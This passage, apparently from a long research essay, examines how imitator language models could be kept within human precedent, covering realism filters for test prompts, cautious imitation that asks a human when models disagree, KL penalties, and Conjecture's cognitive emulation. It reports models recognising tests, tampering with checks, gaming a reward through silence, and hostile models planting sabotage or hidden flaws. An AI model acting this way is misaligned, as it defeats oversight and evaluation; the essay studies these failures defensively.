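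Length also affects how realistic a prompt seems. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving the auditor a generator based on real messages from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The win rate for the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, close to chance, but whole conversations became no more realistic. The judge cited unnatural user behaviour less often, but still cited neat stories and subjects that seemed chosen to test for harm. A short opening may therefore pass a discriminator that would reject the many related documents needed to make prompt B convincing.

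The same researchers also trained a generator and a discriminator against each other to improve both. The training was unstable and never converged, and they soon gave up. They thought the method might work with more effort, so their failure is only weak evidence against training a discriminator for prompts this way.

Discriminators also reject real situations. When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts, it sometimes confidently labelled real use as a test. When it compared two real transcripts, it tended to rate harmful requests as less realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so the same real document could pass one discriminator and fail another. A filter with this bias would reject some prompts that have human precedent only because few people have been in such a situation.

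Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a similar filter, a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite if the message seems implausible. On Claude models, the classifier reduced signs that the target had recognised a test by a median of 37.2%, and by 47.3% when combined with rewritten scenarios. The classifier has to remove artificial details while keeping the unusual circumstances that a test needs, and Anthropic reports that it sometimes intervenes too much or too little. A filter for imitator prompts should instead reject any situation without precedent, even if the prompt is written naturally.

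### How far the evidence applies to imitators

*Measuring eval awareness* (Menon and Aranguri, 2026) compared ten test transcripts with ten real ones and found that judges favoured whichever came second. The order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5. When the judges rated each transcript alone, every real transcript scored higher on average than every test. This result is more relevant to a prompt filter than the comparisons are, because a filter would normally assess one prompt at a time. Ten real transcripts are too few to show how often such a filter would refuse unusual but genuine documents.

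These judgments, like the authorship verdicts Desai and colleagues collected, come from further-trained assistants and don't show how an imitator would continue a text. The transcripts also showed an AI at work, whereas an imitator's prompt would more often be a document written by a person. Even an assistant's behaviour may depend little on how real a test looks, since Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the checks when the tests became more realistic.

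### Starting from a real document

The user can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the model a real document instead of constructing a prompt. A researcher who wants help with a bounded problem can supply her own notes, up to the point where she got stuck. Prompt A then describes a situation that a real person is in. This isn't possible for prompt B, because no real document contains the beginning of a correct solution to alignment along with confirmation that it works.

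Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two recent methods of testing models, both of which start from records of real use. One adds a test request to the end of a real session, and the other has a new model reply at some point in a real conversation. They report that models suspect a test about as often under the second method as they do in ordinary use.

A context that opens with a real record can become less realistic as the model continues it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a method that continues real sessions artificially and compares the realism of each continuation with that of the original session. Ten of the 30 real sessions used for comparison contain misbehaviour, so that a judge can't identify a test by the misbehaviour alone. Developers could similarly compare a researcher's notes with an imitator's continuation after one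 page, five pages and twenty. If the realism fell steadily, they would know roughly when to stop and ask the researcher to write the next part herself.

### Human reviewers

People can judge both whether a document looks real and whether the situation it describes has occurred. A reviewer who works in alignment research knows that nobody has solved the problem, however natural prompt B looks. Human review can also correct automatic judgments. When Souly and colleagues had people examine a sample of transcripts that a model had flagged as sabotage, every flag in the sample was a false alarm.

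The main drawback is the amount of human labor required. *SchemeArena* (2026), a collection of test scenarios, had a model rate the realism of 200 scenarios but had people rate only 40. The human raters used a 12-part rubric and, where necessary, checked outside sources to see whether the tools and working practices were plausible. A prompt filter would need similar care. If each review took five minutes, a service that received a million prompts a day would need more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A laboratory that planned to run 200 carefully chosen prompts could easily review them all, with about 17 hours of work.

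Reviewers will also disagree, partly because they choose different reference classes. One may see prompt B as a researcher reporting results, which happens every day, and another as the first solution to a famous problem. A written list of features would show where they differ, but it wouldn't settle which features matter. Using several reviewers doesn't remove the difficulty either. If three people each wrongly refuse 10% of acceptable prompts, and their mistakes are independent, requiring all three to approve a prompt means refusing 27% of acceptable ones. A majority vote reduces this to about 3%, but it accepts a dangerous prompt when only one reviewer notices the problem.

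Developers can use a model to extend the judgment of a few people, as Liu and colleagues did when they had GPT-4o rate the documents that OLMoTrace retrieved. Its ratings correlated at 0.73 with their human expert's. That is good enough for improving a search tool, but a filter has to be right about the rare prompts that look ordinary but have no precedent, and a correlation across all documents is little evidence of accuracy on those prompts. Human reviewers cannot replace a capable discriminator either, because a document that convinces a person may still contain clues that the main model can recognise. Reviewers are therefore most useful for deciding whether the situation has precedent, while the job of deciding whether the document looks genuine is better suited to a model.

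## Asking a person when the data do not show what a human would do

Searching for precedent requires someone to list the features that two situations must share. An imitator would not need this list if it kept several explanations of how its demonstrators behave and compared their predictions. If all the explanations that fit the data predict nearly the same action, the data show what a human would do, even in a context nobody has been in before. If those explanations disagree, the imitator can ask a person.

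Explanations that depend on an irrelevant feature predict the records badly and lose credibility, so the evidence determines which features matter. Unprecedented stakes are still a reason to ask a person, because the records are equally consistent with people behaving differently at such stakes and with people behaving as usual.

### From disagreement to a question

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm. At each step, either the demonstrator or the imitator chooses an action, such as the next message to a client, and the world responds with an observation. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator. Each model $\pi$ gives every action a probability after any history $h$, and each has a prior weight $w(\pi)$. The weights then change according to

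$$w(\pi\mid h_{<t})\propto w(\pi)\prod_{k<t:\,q_k=1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k}),$$

where $q_k=1$ marks the steps at which the demonstrator chose the action. The imitator's own actions are no evidence about the human, so they don't count.

Observations, including strange prompts, don't change the weights either. The predictors in the floor argument treat a prompt as evidence of who wrote it, and may infer that the author is a hostile AI. Here the programmers know who the demonstrator is, and the imitator is uncertain only about what that person would do.

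The imitator next ranks the models by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. The third model has 6.25% of the combined weight of the top three, so it qualifies. The fourth has 4% of the total, so it doesn't. A smaller $\alpha$ admits more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

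For each action $a$, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any qualifying model gives it:

$$\pi^i(a\mid h_{<t})=\min_{\pi'\in\text{top set}}\pi'(a\mid h_{<t}).$$

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability, $\theta$. The demonstrator then chooses the action, which provides new data. The table shows two contexts with two models and two actions.

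| Context | First model | Second model | Imitator's own probabilities | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.30 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models, so with equal weights it would take the second action 25% of the time in the unfamiliar context. If the first model is correct, that is two and a half times as often as the human would take it. The cautious imitator takes the second action on its own 10% of the time, and the human chooses it in another 3% of cases (0.30 × 0.10), for a total of 13%.

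The chance of asking measures ignorance about the demonstrator, not randomness in the demonstrator's behavior. If every qualifying model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two greetings a person might use, the minimums are also 0.5 and 0.5. They sum to 1, so the imitator never asks.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the algorithm with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the agent says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. This gives $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't match the right probabilities.

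With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per 32,768-step run, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. Clients want a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so it asked a question in about 4% of those steps. After 1,000 steps of one run, the qualifying models still gave one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used 0.11. The example shows that the method can work when the list of models is short and certain to contain the true one, but such a list would be much harder to make for a real person.

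### What the theorems guarantee

Two theorems describe how often the imitator asks and how much danger it adds. Both assume that the list contains a model $\pi^d$ that matches the demonstrator exactly. If there are $|A|$ possible actions, the first theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta(h_{<t})^3\right]\le s,\qquad s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\right).$$

Since the sum of the cubes of the chance of asking is finite over an endless run, that chance must shrink towards zero, but the questions need not stop. For example, if the chance fell like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and keep asking after that.

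The second theorem, which concerns bad events, requires the correct model to stay among the qualifying models throughout the run. The probability of this is at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)$, where $w(\pi^d)$ is the correct model's prior weight, so setting $\alpha$ to a hundredth of that weight makes it at least 99%. The theorem also assumes that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose earlier actions. A person who grew careless after hundreds of questions would violate this assumption.

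Let $B$ be a bad event within the first $t$ steps, with probability $P_d(B)$ if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let $D$ be the event that $B$ happens while the correct model still qualifies. The probability of $D$ under the imitator satisfies

$$P_i(D)\le\frac{t^2s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2s}{27P_d(B)}-3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3P_d(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

This limit falls very slowly towards zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda stress that the result, unlike earlier theory, doesn't require a limit on how bad the event could be.

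In the travel example, with equal prior weights, $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, which is too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The second theorem is just as loose. Rearranging its proof shows that the limit can fall below 1 only if $P_d(B)$ is less than $e^{-(t^2s)^{1/3}}$. With two actions, 100 steps, a prior weight of one half on the correct model and $\alpha=0.005$, $P_d(B)$ would have to be below about $10^{-9000}$, so the formula gives no useful limit for a one-in-a-million disaster.

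While the correct model qualifies, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. Counting the actions the human chooses when asked, an action's total probability is at most $(1+\theta)$ times the human's, where $\theta$ is the chance of asking at that step. An action the human would never take therefore has probability zero. Over a run, these factors multiply, and their product is at most $e$ raised to the sum of the chances of asking. If that sum is at most 3 in every run where a given disaster happens, the disaster is at most about 20 times as likely as it would be with the human in charge.

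The same reasoning limits the influence of a hostile model on the list, such as one that predicts the demonstrator perfectly until some signal appears and then recommends sabotage. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the paper, presents this limit as the main appeal. As long as the correct model also qualifies and gives sabotage no probability, the hostile model can only make the imitator ask a question. But the imitator may ask many questions if the list contains a different hostile model for each of many possible signals.

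Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that their two requirements are the main weakness. Any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong, and they have no general advice on estimating $w(\pi^d)$, which the programmers need to choose $\alpha$. They think a close approximation on the list would plausibly be enough, but they don't prove it.

### Why checking the first prompt is not enough

The algorithm compares its models again at every step, whereas the filters discussed so far mostly examine the opening prompt. Prompt A, the researcher's notes on a bounded problem, starts in a familiar context, but on page three the imitator might write that an approach worked when a real researcher would have found the mistake. Page four then has to follow from a result nobody has obtained, and each later page can take the notes further from anything in the record.

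*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how such errors can accumulate. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the contexts an expert encounters. One mistake can lead it into contexts the expert never visited, where it may get every later step wrong. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the extra loss over $T$ steps can be as high as about $T^2\varepsilon$. With one mistake in 10,000 steps and a run of 1,000 steps, that is 100, compared with at most $T\varepsilon = 0.1$ if each mistake affected only one step.

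One solution is to ask the expert what to do in the contexts that the imitator itself creates. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), described in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), does this during training. It runs the current imitator, records what the expert would have done at each point, adds these answers to the data and trains again. The extra loss then grows roughly as $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. This is a great improvement if the expert can recover quickly, as when a car drifts slightly towards the edge of the road, but no improvement if a single mistake ruins the rest of the run.

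More recent theory suggests that errors need not accumulate. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study imitators trained with logarithmic loss, the kind developers use for language models. They prove that longer runs don't necessarily require more data to reach a given level of performance. The proof requires that the total reward of a run has a fixed range and that the set of models the learner can choose from is limited in complexity and includes the expert. When they trained imitators to control a simulated walker and play an Atari game, longer runs did not make performance worse relative to the expert. Their language experiments mostly showed the same result, though less clearly.

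Under the same assumptions, they also show that querying the expert during training has no general advantage over learning from recordings. This supports filtering the opening prompt, because it implies that an imitator that starts in a familiar context can stay in familiar contexts. But the guarantee concerns average performance on runs that start as the training runs did, so it does not rule out rare disasters.

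The assumption that the learner can represent the expert exactly is also crucial. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that without it, the learner's error can grow with the length of the text. The paper measures the difference between distributions of whole texts, on a scale where zero means identical. In some cases, the best available model differs from the expert by $\varepsilon^2$, but next-token training picks a model that differs by on the order of $\varepsilon^2H$ for texts of $H$ tokens, up to a maximum. Ignoring constant factors, a difference of 0.0001 could become 0.1 over 1,000 tokens.

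Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case. A different estimator avoids it in principle but takes an impractical amount of computation. Since no language model reproduces human writers exactly, their result is probably closer to the real situation than Foster and colleagues' guarantee. But a worst-case proof doesn't show how often training on real text produces such bad cases. A developer who checks only the first prompt is therefore relying more on luck in training than one who repeats the check as the text grows.

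### Staying close to an imitator

The usual penalty for straying from the original imitator during reinforcement learning is meant to keep an agent close to its human demonstrators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al.) explains why this penalty may fail even if the original imitator is an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

Even if the imitator is close to the human and the agent is close to the imitator, the agent may not be close to the human, because the penalty is a KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a human never takes some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. By the training measure, this is a good imitation, because the divergence from the human to the imitator is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, but the divergence from the agent to the human is infinite, because the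 agent sometimes takes an action the human never would.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem about unprecedented events shows how small the penalty can be. Let $\xi$ be the Bayesian imitator, $E$ an event that has never happened before, and $U$ the reward that the agent tries to maximise. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that computes something. For any value $v$ below the best achievable reward, once $E$ occurs there is a policy $\pi$ that earns more than $v$ with a penalty of

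$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<\frac{d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(x))}{\log 2},$$

where $d$ is a small constant and $\xi(x)$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The proof uses the twin hypotheses described earlier, in this case ones that maximise reward after $E$. The agent pays once for switching to a twin and can follow it cheaply from then on. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the switch is cheap too, however long the agent then continues.

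To test whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open model Mixtral played the student and was also the imitator the agent had to stay close to. The agent earned a reward when another model rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Over a 256-token conversation, the agent could depart from Mixtral by a total of either 10 or 20 nats.

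The agents learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. After a few silent exchanges, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the agents used most of their allowance in the first few replies and needed little afterwards. With 20 nats, they also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the agent with 20 nats to plain Mixtral only 11.3% of the time.

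A policy with probability $p$ under the imitator has a KL divergence from it of about $-\ln p$ nats, so a limit of 10 nats allows behaviour that occurs about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even that small a share of real conversations. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no count of the training data to confirm it. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the whole theorem, because the agents' silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

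The conversation started normally, so no check on the opening would have caught the problem. The agent's own silence produced the strange context in which more silence became likely. Compared with shorter conversations under the same total allowance, longer ones had about as much silence when the allowance was 10 nats and more when it was 20, even though the average departure per token was smaller.

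Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one. The cautious imitator's probabilities are never higher than the human's while the correct model qualifies, so an agent's divergence from it is at least as large as its divergence from the human. Limiting the divergence from the cautious imitator therefore also limits the divergence from the human. In the unfamiliar context from the table, always taking the second action diverges by 2.3 nats from the cautious imitator but only 1.4 from the average of the two models. If the first model is correct, the divergence from the human is also 2.3. Sometimes no action fits within the limit, and the agent has to stop or ask for help.

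### Whether the method forbids useful novelty

People can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced. Someone might reward an AI for winning a game of chess or curing malaria, even if no person would have taken many of the steps it took. Critics therefore object that a system limited to what humans might do stops working where it would be most useful.

One reply is that rewards have limits too. If past examples show clearly which results deserve a reward in a new situation, they may also show what normal behaviour would be there. The reply seems weak for malaria, since counting cases is much easier than predicting how a person would cure it. It is more persuasive for prompt B, the full solution to alignment, because nobody knows how to check such a solution reliably, and rewarding solutions that look right would encourage convincing mistakes.

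The method also allows more novelty than the objection implies. An imitator can add two numbers that nobody has added before, because all the models that fit the record give the same answer. An agent trained from the cautious imitator can also favour rare human actions over common ones. With an allowance of 10 nats, it could in principle match the best of about 20,000 attempts by the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" from this approach but concede that it may prevent an AI from reaching its full potential.

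Asking the demonstrator cannot supply an ability she lacks. If the imitator reaches the first difficult step of prompt B and asks a researcher what to write, she may not know. Her answer creates a precedent for that context, but it may be a mistake or an admission that she is stuck. The theorems compare the imitator only with her, so whatever she does counts as correct.

The person could be more helpful if the imitator showed her a possible next step and asked whether it was sound, because she might recognise a good idea she would not have had. But this is a different question from what she would do herself, and the theorems don't cover her answers. She could approve a persuasive but flawed proposal that she would never have written.

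### Cost and approximations

Nobody can run the full algorithm on a realistic list of models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest listing every program that runs in linear time and halving the prior weight for each extra bit of length. This makes the calculation possible in principle, but a program of only 1,000 bits would have a prior weight of about $10^{-301}$, and $\alpha$ should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than that. A program that described a person well would surely be far longer.

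The method also needs a sensible unit of action. If two language models disagreed by 0.02 on every token, the imitator would ask roughly ten questions in a text of 500 tokens, many of them about the choice between synonyms. Treating the whole text as one action would allow at most one question. But small disagreements add up, and if each token were chosen independently with the probabilities in the familiar row of the table, the chance of asking would be about one half. Developers would probably need to compare what the models propose to do and ignore differences in wording. They would still have to decide which differences matter.

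An obvious approximation is to train several networks and ask a person when they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite an earlier imitator that did this and was more robust. They also cite a method in which the imitator, once it started asking, continued until its estimated error fell well below the level that had triggered the first question. The person answered more questions in total but was interrupted less often.

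The networks may agree because they share a mistake. Networks with similar designs and the same training data may extrapolate in the same way, and perhaps none of them represents the correct explanation. Cohen and colleagues are therefore reluctant to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important explanations. For prompt B, ten networks could all confidently make the same error without asking a person. The method would still be useful for catching ordinary mistakes, where missing some disagreements is tolerable.

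Cohen and colleagues describe a practical approximation as an open problem and call for a major effort by industry to produce one. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) presents a similarly cautious technique for training a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. It uses an ensemble to estimate how much people would like each answer and relies on the lowest estimate. This discourages answers whose value is uncertain, but it doesn't estimate what a human would have written or hand the decision to a person when the estimates disagree.

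## Reproducing human reasoning one step at a time

The cautious imitator decides at each step whether a person should act in its place, but nothing constrains how it works out what that person would do. A stricter idea is to require every reasoning step between the prompt and the answer to be one a person might have taken. In February 2023, Conjecture proposed a research programme of this kind, called cognitive emulation. It acknowledged that others, including the research organisation Ought, had suggested similar ideas.

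### Emulating thought instead of brains

Conjecture wanted to build systems whose limits developers could predict. Such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture considered this far simpler than building a fully aligned AI, and a useful step towards one.

Cognitive emulation copies human reasoning at a higher level than a brain simulation, which would copy neurons. Each piece of reasoning could run on a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it produces the output that the human reasoning would and nothing unexplained happens in the background by default. Conjecture compares this to Rust, a programming language that prevents unsafe uses of memory unless the programmer marks a section of code "unsafe", which shows readers where to check for problems.

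Conjecture wanted developers to track unexplained computation in the same way. It called this "Magic", meaning anything that works well without anyone knowing how. Most of modern machine learning counts as Magic, and so does much of human intuition. A cognitive emulation would still contain some Magic, but its developers would use as little as possible and record where and why they used it.

Conjecture wanted a system that people could trust by examining the system itself. The usual reason for trusting a copy of a person is instead how the copy was made. Someone might trust a brain upload because the copying process was accurate, even though the upload is a black box. Similarly, any trust in an ordinary imitator comes from its training on human behaviour.

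The other half of Conjecture's argument is that we know from long experience where human thinking works tolerably well, or at least where the damage stays within acceptable limits. Laws and institutions depend on this experience because they take human limits for granted. With current models, by contrast, developers can't tell when a system leaves the familiar range. People discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only long after its release. Conjecture doesn't claim that people are inherently safe, or that they would stay safe after 100,000 years of improving themselves.

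One part of the plan fits badly with this reasoning. Conjecture expects that developers could apply a human-like system to many different tasks and mostly leave out emotions, values and desires. But in a footnote it lists emotional, cultural and self-preserving constraints among the things that laws assume about people. Fear of prison deters some fraudsters, for example, but it wouldn't deter a system that didn't care what happened to it. Nobody has a record of how human reasoning works with all these constraints removed, so the system would lack precedent in an important respect even if each of its steps looked familiar.

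Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems that show users how they work in readable language and let users edit the steps to correct mistakes. Developers would build a library of human-level routines rather than rely on the most capable model available. They would use language models sparingly and train each for a specific task. A person would stay involved throughout, and there would be no autonomous agents. Developers would also avoid using optimisation to train a complete policy from start to finish, because nobody understands the process that would then shape the system's goals.

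Conjecture accepts that the result would be less powerful than a superintelligence and considers this the point of the design. It expects the main danger to shift from misaligned systems to human misuse. According to the original proposal, a malicious or careless user could still cause a disaster.

### The swap test

Conjecture offers one test of whether developers have succeeded. They should be able to replace the people in any scheme with cognitive emulations without breaking the scheme or drastically changing its behaviour. Conjecture calls a system that fails this test "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

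Suppose an emulation replaced a hospital pharmacist who checks every prescription. It should approve about the same prescriptions, question the same unusual doses and call the doctor in the same doubtful cases. If the pharmacist would refuse a manager's request to skip the checks on a busy day, the emulation should too.

The test is useful because developers can run it without settling how people think. But an ordinary imitator that copied the pharmacist's decisions accurately would also pass, so a pass doesn't show that the reasoning is human. The test can also miss rare failures. If 3,000 trials produce no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by the common rule that the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of trials.

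The result also applies only to the schemes that developers have tried. A replacement that behaves well in a hospital with inspectors, colleagues and written records may behave differently in a company that has none of these. The same is true of people, but we have centuries of evidence about which arrangements of people go wrong.

### Objections to the human standard

In the first objection in the comments on the proposal, a commenter disputed Conjecture's claim that we have a lot of experience building safe and beneficial systems out of people. The commenter wrote that we don't seem to know how to build a corporation, or an economy, whose most powerful leaders don't behave like film villains, and that even organisations devoted to AI safety race for capabilities. Conjecture had itself said it was withholding technical details because most other developers were racing.

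Another commenter replied that food companies don't knowingly and routinely poison people, and that medicine now seems to do more good than harm, both improvements on Victorian times. A third answered with examples of harmful additives and withdrawn drugs. Cognitive emulation only requires that the failures of human institutions be familiar and usually recoverable, not that the institutions be good. This is probably true of most hospitals and laboratories, but much less clearly true of an arms race. All the evidence also comes from people, who, unlike software, need sleep and can't copy themselves.

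A later commenter turned this last point into a dilemma. One emulation working at human speed offers an employer little more than a new hire would. A thousand emulations running a thousand times faster would do a million years of work every year, but together they would be a completely different kind of system, and nobody had explained how to align it.

The dilemma leaves out the cases in between. Twenty emulations working at normal speed would resemble an ordinary research group, which has plenty of precedent, and they might be cheaper or available in a field with few experts. But developers would face commercial pressure to add more copies and run them faster. Nothing in the reasoning of a single emulation would prevent this, so developers would need a separate limit on the number and speed of copies.

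Others objected to the idea that human reasoning is easy to follow. A club-level chess player commented that most of his ability to find good moves comes from intuition, trained by puzzles and games, which he can only partly put into words. The chess program AlphaZero seemed to him to play in much the same way. If he is right, a system that was good at chess for human reasons would contain a great deal of Magic. Someone else pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they had a good way of writing numbers, and that a person who knew no classical mechanics would understand nothing in Einstein's mind. The person checking a step can therefore fail to understand it even when it is a step a human would take.

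Several commenters thought the proposal too vague to assess, and one called it a wish rather than a research agenda. Another thought it resembled the kinds of AI that people had tried to build before deep learning, with little success. A commenter who liked the approach estimated that it would take 10 to 15 years, and expected mainstream AI to become catastrophically dangerous in about five. Conjecture had already conceded that its path was slower. It compared the choice to one between AlphaZero and Deep Blue, an earlier chess computer that needed much more specialised human work and was far weaker.

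### What Conjecture built

By February 2024, Conjecture had grown from seven people to 20. In *2 Years*, a review of the company's progress, Leahy (2024) reported that it had built language models, published research and advised politicians. Two of its founders, Leahy and Alfour (2024), give the fullest account of its later technical plans in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*.

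They argue that people want AI to run the kind of instructions one could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern, so developers should treat AI as software and test each part of it. They complain that current evaluations can't do this, because nobody can isolate the parts of a neural network or predict what else will change when a developer fixes one failure.

The roadmap has five phases. The first is tactics.dev, a platform for running small programs that call language models. The second is CTAC, a language for writing these programs that is somewhere between a programming language and a way of writing prompts. CTAC was inspired by Ltac, a language for automating steps in mathematical proofs. If a step fails in Ltac, a single command can restore the earlier state. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for reasoning, including one to make the system review its recent steps and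 another to turn those steps into a reusable program. In December 2024 they described CTAC as an early proof of concept.

The third phase is to combine many small programs without losing control of the whole. People could review a program before it runs, watch and pause it as it runs, or study the record of what it did. Leahy and Alfour's example is Voyager, in which GPT-4 learned to play the video game Minecraft by writing short programs that could call earlier ones. Anyone who knows the programming language can read these programs, which makes the system's abilities much easier to inspect than changes to a neural network. But the collection soon became untidy and harder to manage, even though each program was short and readable. Voyager first wrote sensible programs for making a chest and mining coal, but later wrote a narrow one for catching exactly five fish safely and a second version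 of another for mining five pieces of coal.

In the fourth phase, developers would teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check what it had concluded from each, and undo any lesson with unwanted effects. Ideally they would start with an "Empty Language Model" that had learned patterns but no facts. This would help developers restrict prompts, because they would know what the model had generalised from each document as well as which documents it had read. Leahy and Alfour said that such a model was too expensive to build. They worked on fine-tuning instead and reported significant progress, though they called the research highly speculative.

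Cognitive emulation is the last phase. One milestone would be to collect the techniques mathematicians use to find proofs, many of which they pass on only in conversation, in a form that software can reuse. Leahy and Alfour said they had already done a fair amount of work on emulation, but left their account of human cognition and how to achieve it for later. The roadmap describes the tools in some detail but gives no results from the swap test and doesn't compare an emulation's reasoning with a person's.

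In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. In June 2026, the *Our Story* page on Conjecture's website still described a team working on cognitive emulation, but the newest article it listed was the 2024 roadmap. There is no finished system to examine, so the proposal is best judged on its reasoning.

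### Judging steps or judging results

Developers can pursue human-like reasoning without Conjecture's tools by having people approve each step a model writes. They can instead judge only the result, for example by running a program to see whether it works. This takes less work and is often more reliable, but it requires a result that someone can check. Prompt A, the researcher's notes on a bounded problem, may lead to a prediction she can test next week. Prompt B, the full solution to AI alignment, leads to a document that nobody knows how to check reliably.

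Suppose a model produces a correct solution to a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a persuasive but wrong one once in 100. A reviewer who looks only at the conclusion accepts both kinds, so 99% of the solutions she accepts are wrong. Now suppose she checks every step, never rejects a good one, and notices a bad one 90% of the time. If each wrong solution has three bad steps and she notices each independently, she accepts only one in 1,000 wrong solutions, and about 9% of the solutions she accepts are wrong. But if each wrong solution has only one bad step, she accepts one in ten of them, and 91% of the solutions she accepts are still wrong.

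Checking steps is therefore a good defence against careless work, which tends to contain several mistakes, but a much weaker one against a hostile author, who needs only one flaw and would put it where reviewers are least likely to look.

Reviewers need to check both whether a person might have written a step and whether the step is correct. If they check only for human precedent, they will accept common mistakes, such as dividing both sides of an equation by a quantity that might be zero. A reviewer who checks only for correctness will accept an ingenious lemma that no mathematician would have thought of, and so miss the first sign that the model is no longer predicting a human. Reviewers may also be unable to tell whether a step is correct.

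How developers use the reviewers' judgments also matters. Rejecting bad steps leaves the model itself unchanged, but training the model to write steps that reviewers approve may teach it either to reason better or to write more convincing steps. If the reviewers can't tell the difference, both earn the same reward.

### Ordinary steps and an unusual whole

Suppose prompt A concerns an instrument whose readings drift during the day. In the notes, the researcher might list what they know, suggest four causes, choose the easiest one to test, predict the result, compare the prediction with the data and cross out that cause. Researchers routinely do each of these things. Twenty such steps make a plausible week of notes, so both the individual steps and the notes as a whole have precedent.

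A chain of reasoning can lack human precedent even when each step has one. If the model went on for 50,000 steps, or combined the working habits of 30 specialties, each line might still look familiar, but no person has ever produced such notes. Banks face a similar problem when customers split a large cash deposit into many small ones. No single deposit looks suspicious, so the bank has to examine the pattern.

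Success can be unusual in the same way. Suppose a good researcher gets each difficult step right 80% of the time. Her chance of getting ten in a row right is about 11%, and her chance of getting 50 in a row right is about one in 70,000. An accurate imitator would make mistakes at the same rate, so its notes would normally look human. But if a reviewer deletes each wrong step and asks the model to try again, the model needs only about 63 attempts on average to produce 50 correct steps. The resulting notes show an unbroken run of correct steps that almost no real notebook contains.

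The model reads these notes as it continues. If an advanced AI would get each step right 99% of the time, then 50 correct steps multiply the odds of such an author by

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.80}\right)^{50}\approx 42{,}000.$$

If the model initially assigned a one-in-a-million probability to a hostile AI of this kind having written the notes, that probability would now be about 4%. Ordinary AI authors are far more common, so the same evidence would make it almost certain that one of them wrote the notes. The reviewer approved only steps that a person might have taken, but together her approvals amount to superhuman conditioning.

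Fifty correct steps in a row are normal in a journal article, because authors remove their false starts before publishing, but they would be strange in a laboratory notebook. A reviewer who corrects the model should therefore either present the text as a finished paper or leave the mistakes in and correct them in later notes, as a researcher would. Leaving the mistakes in gives the model a more realistic context but makes the text longer.

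A reviewer needs to check the reasoning as a whole as well as each step. She could stop every ten steps and ask whether one person, or a small group, could have got this far in the time the notes describe. If not, the notes no longer have a human precedent, even if she can't identify the step where they lost it.

### Long chains and separate runs

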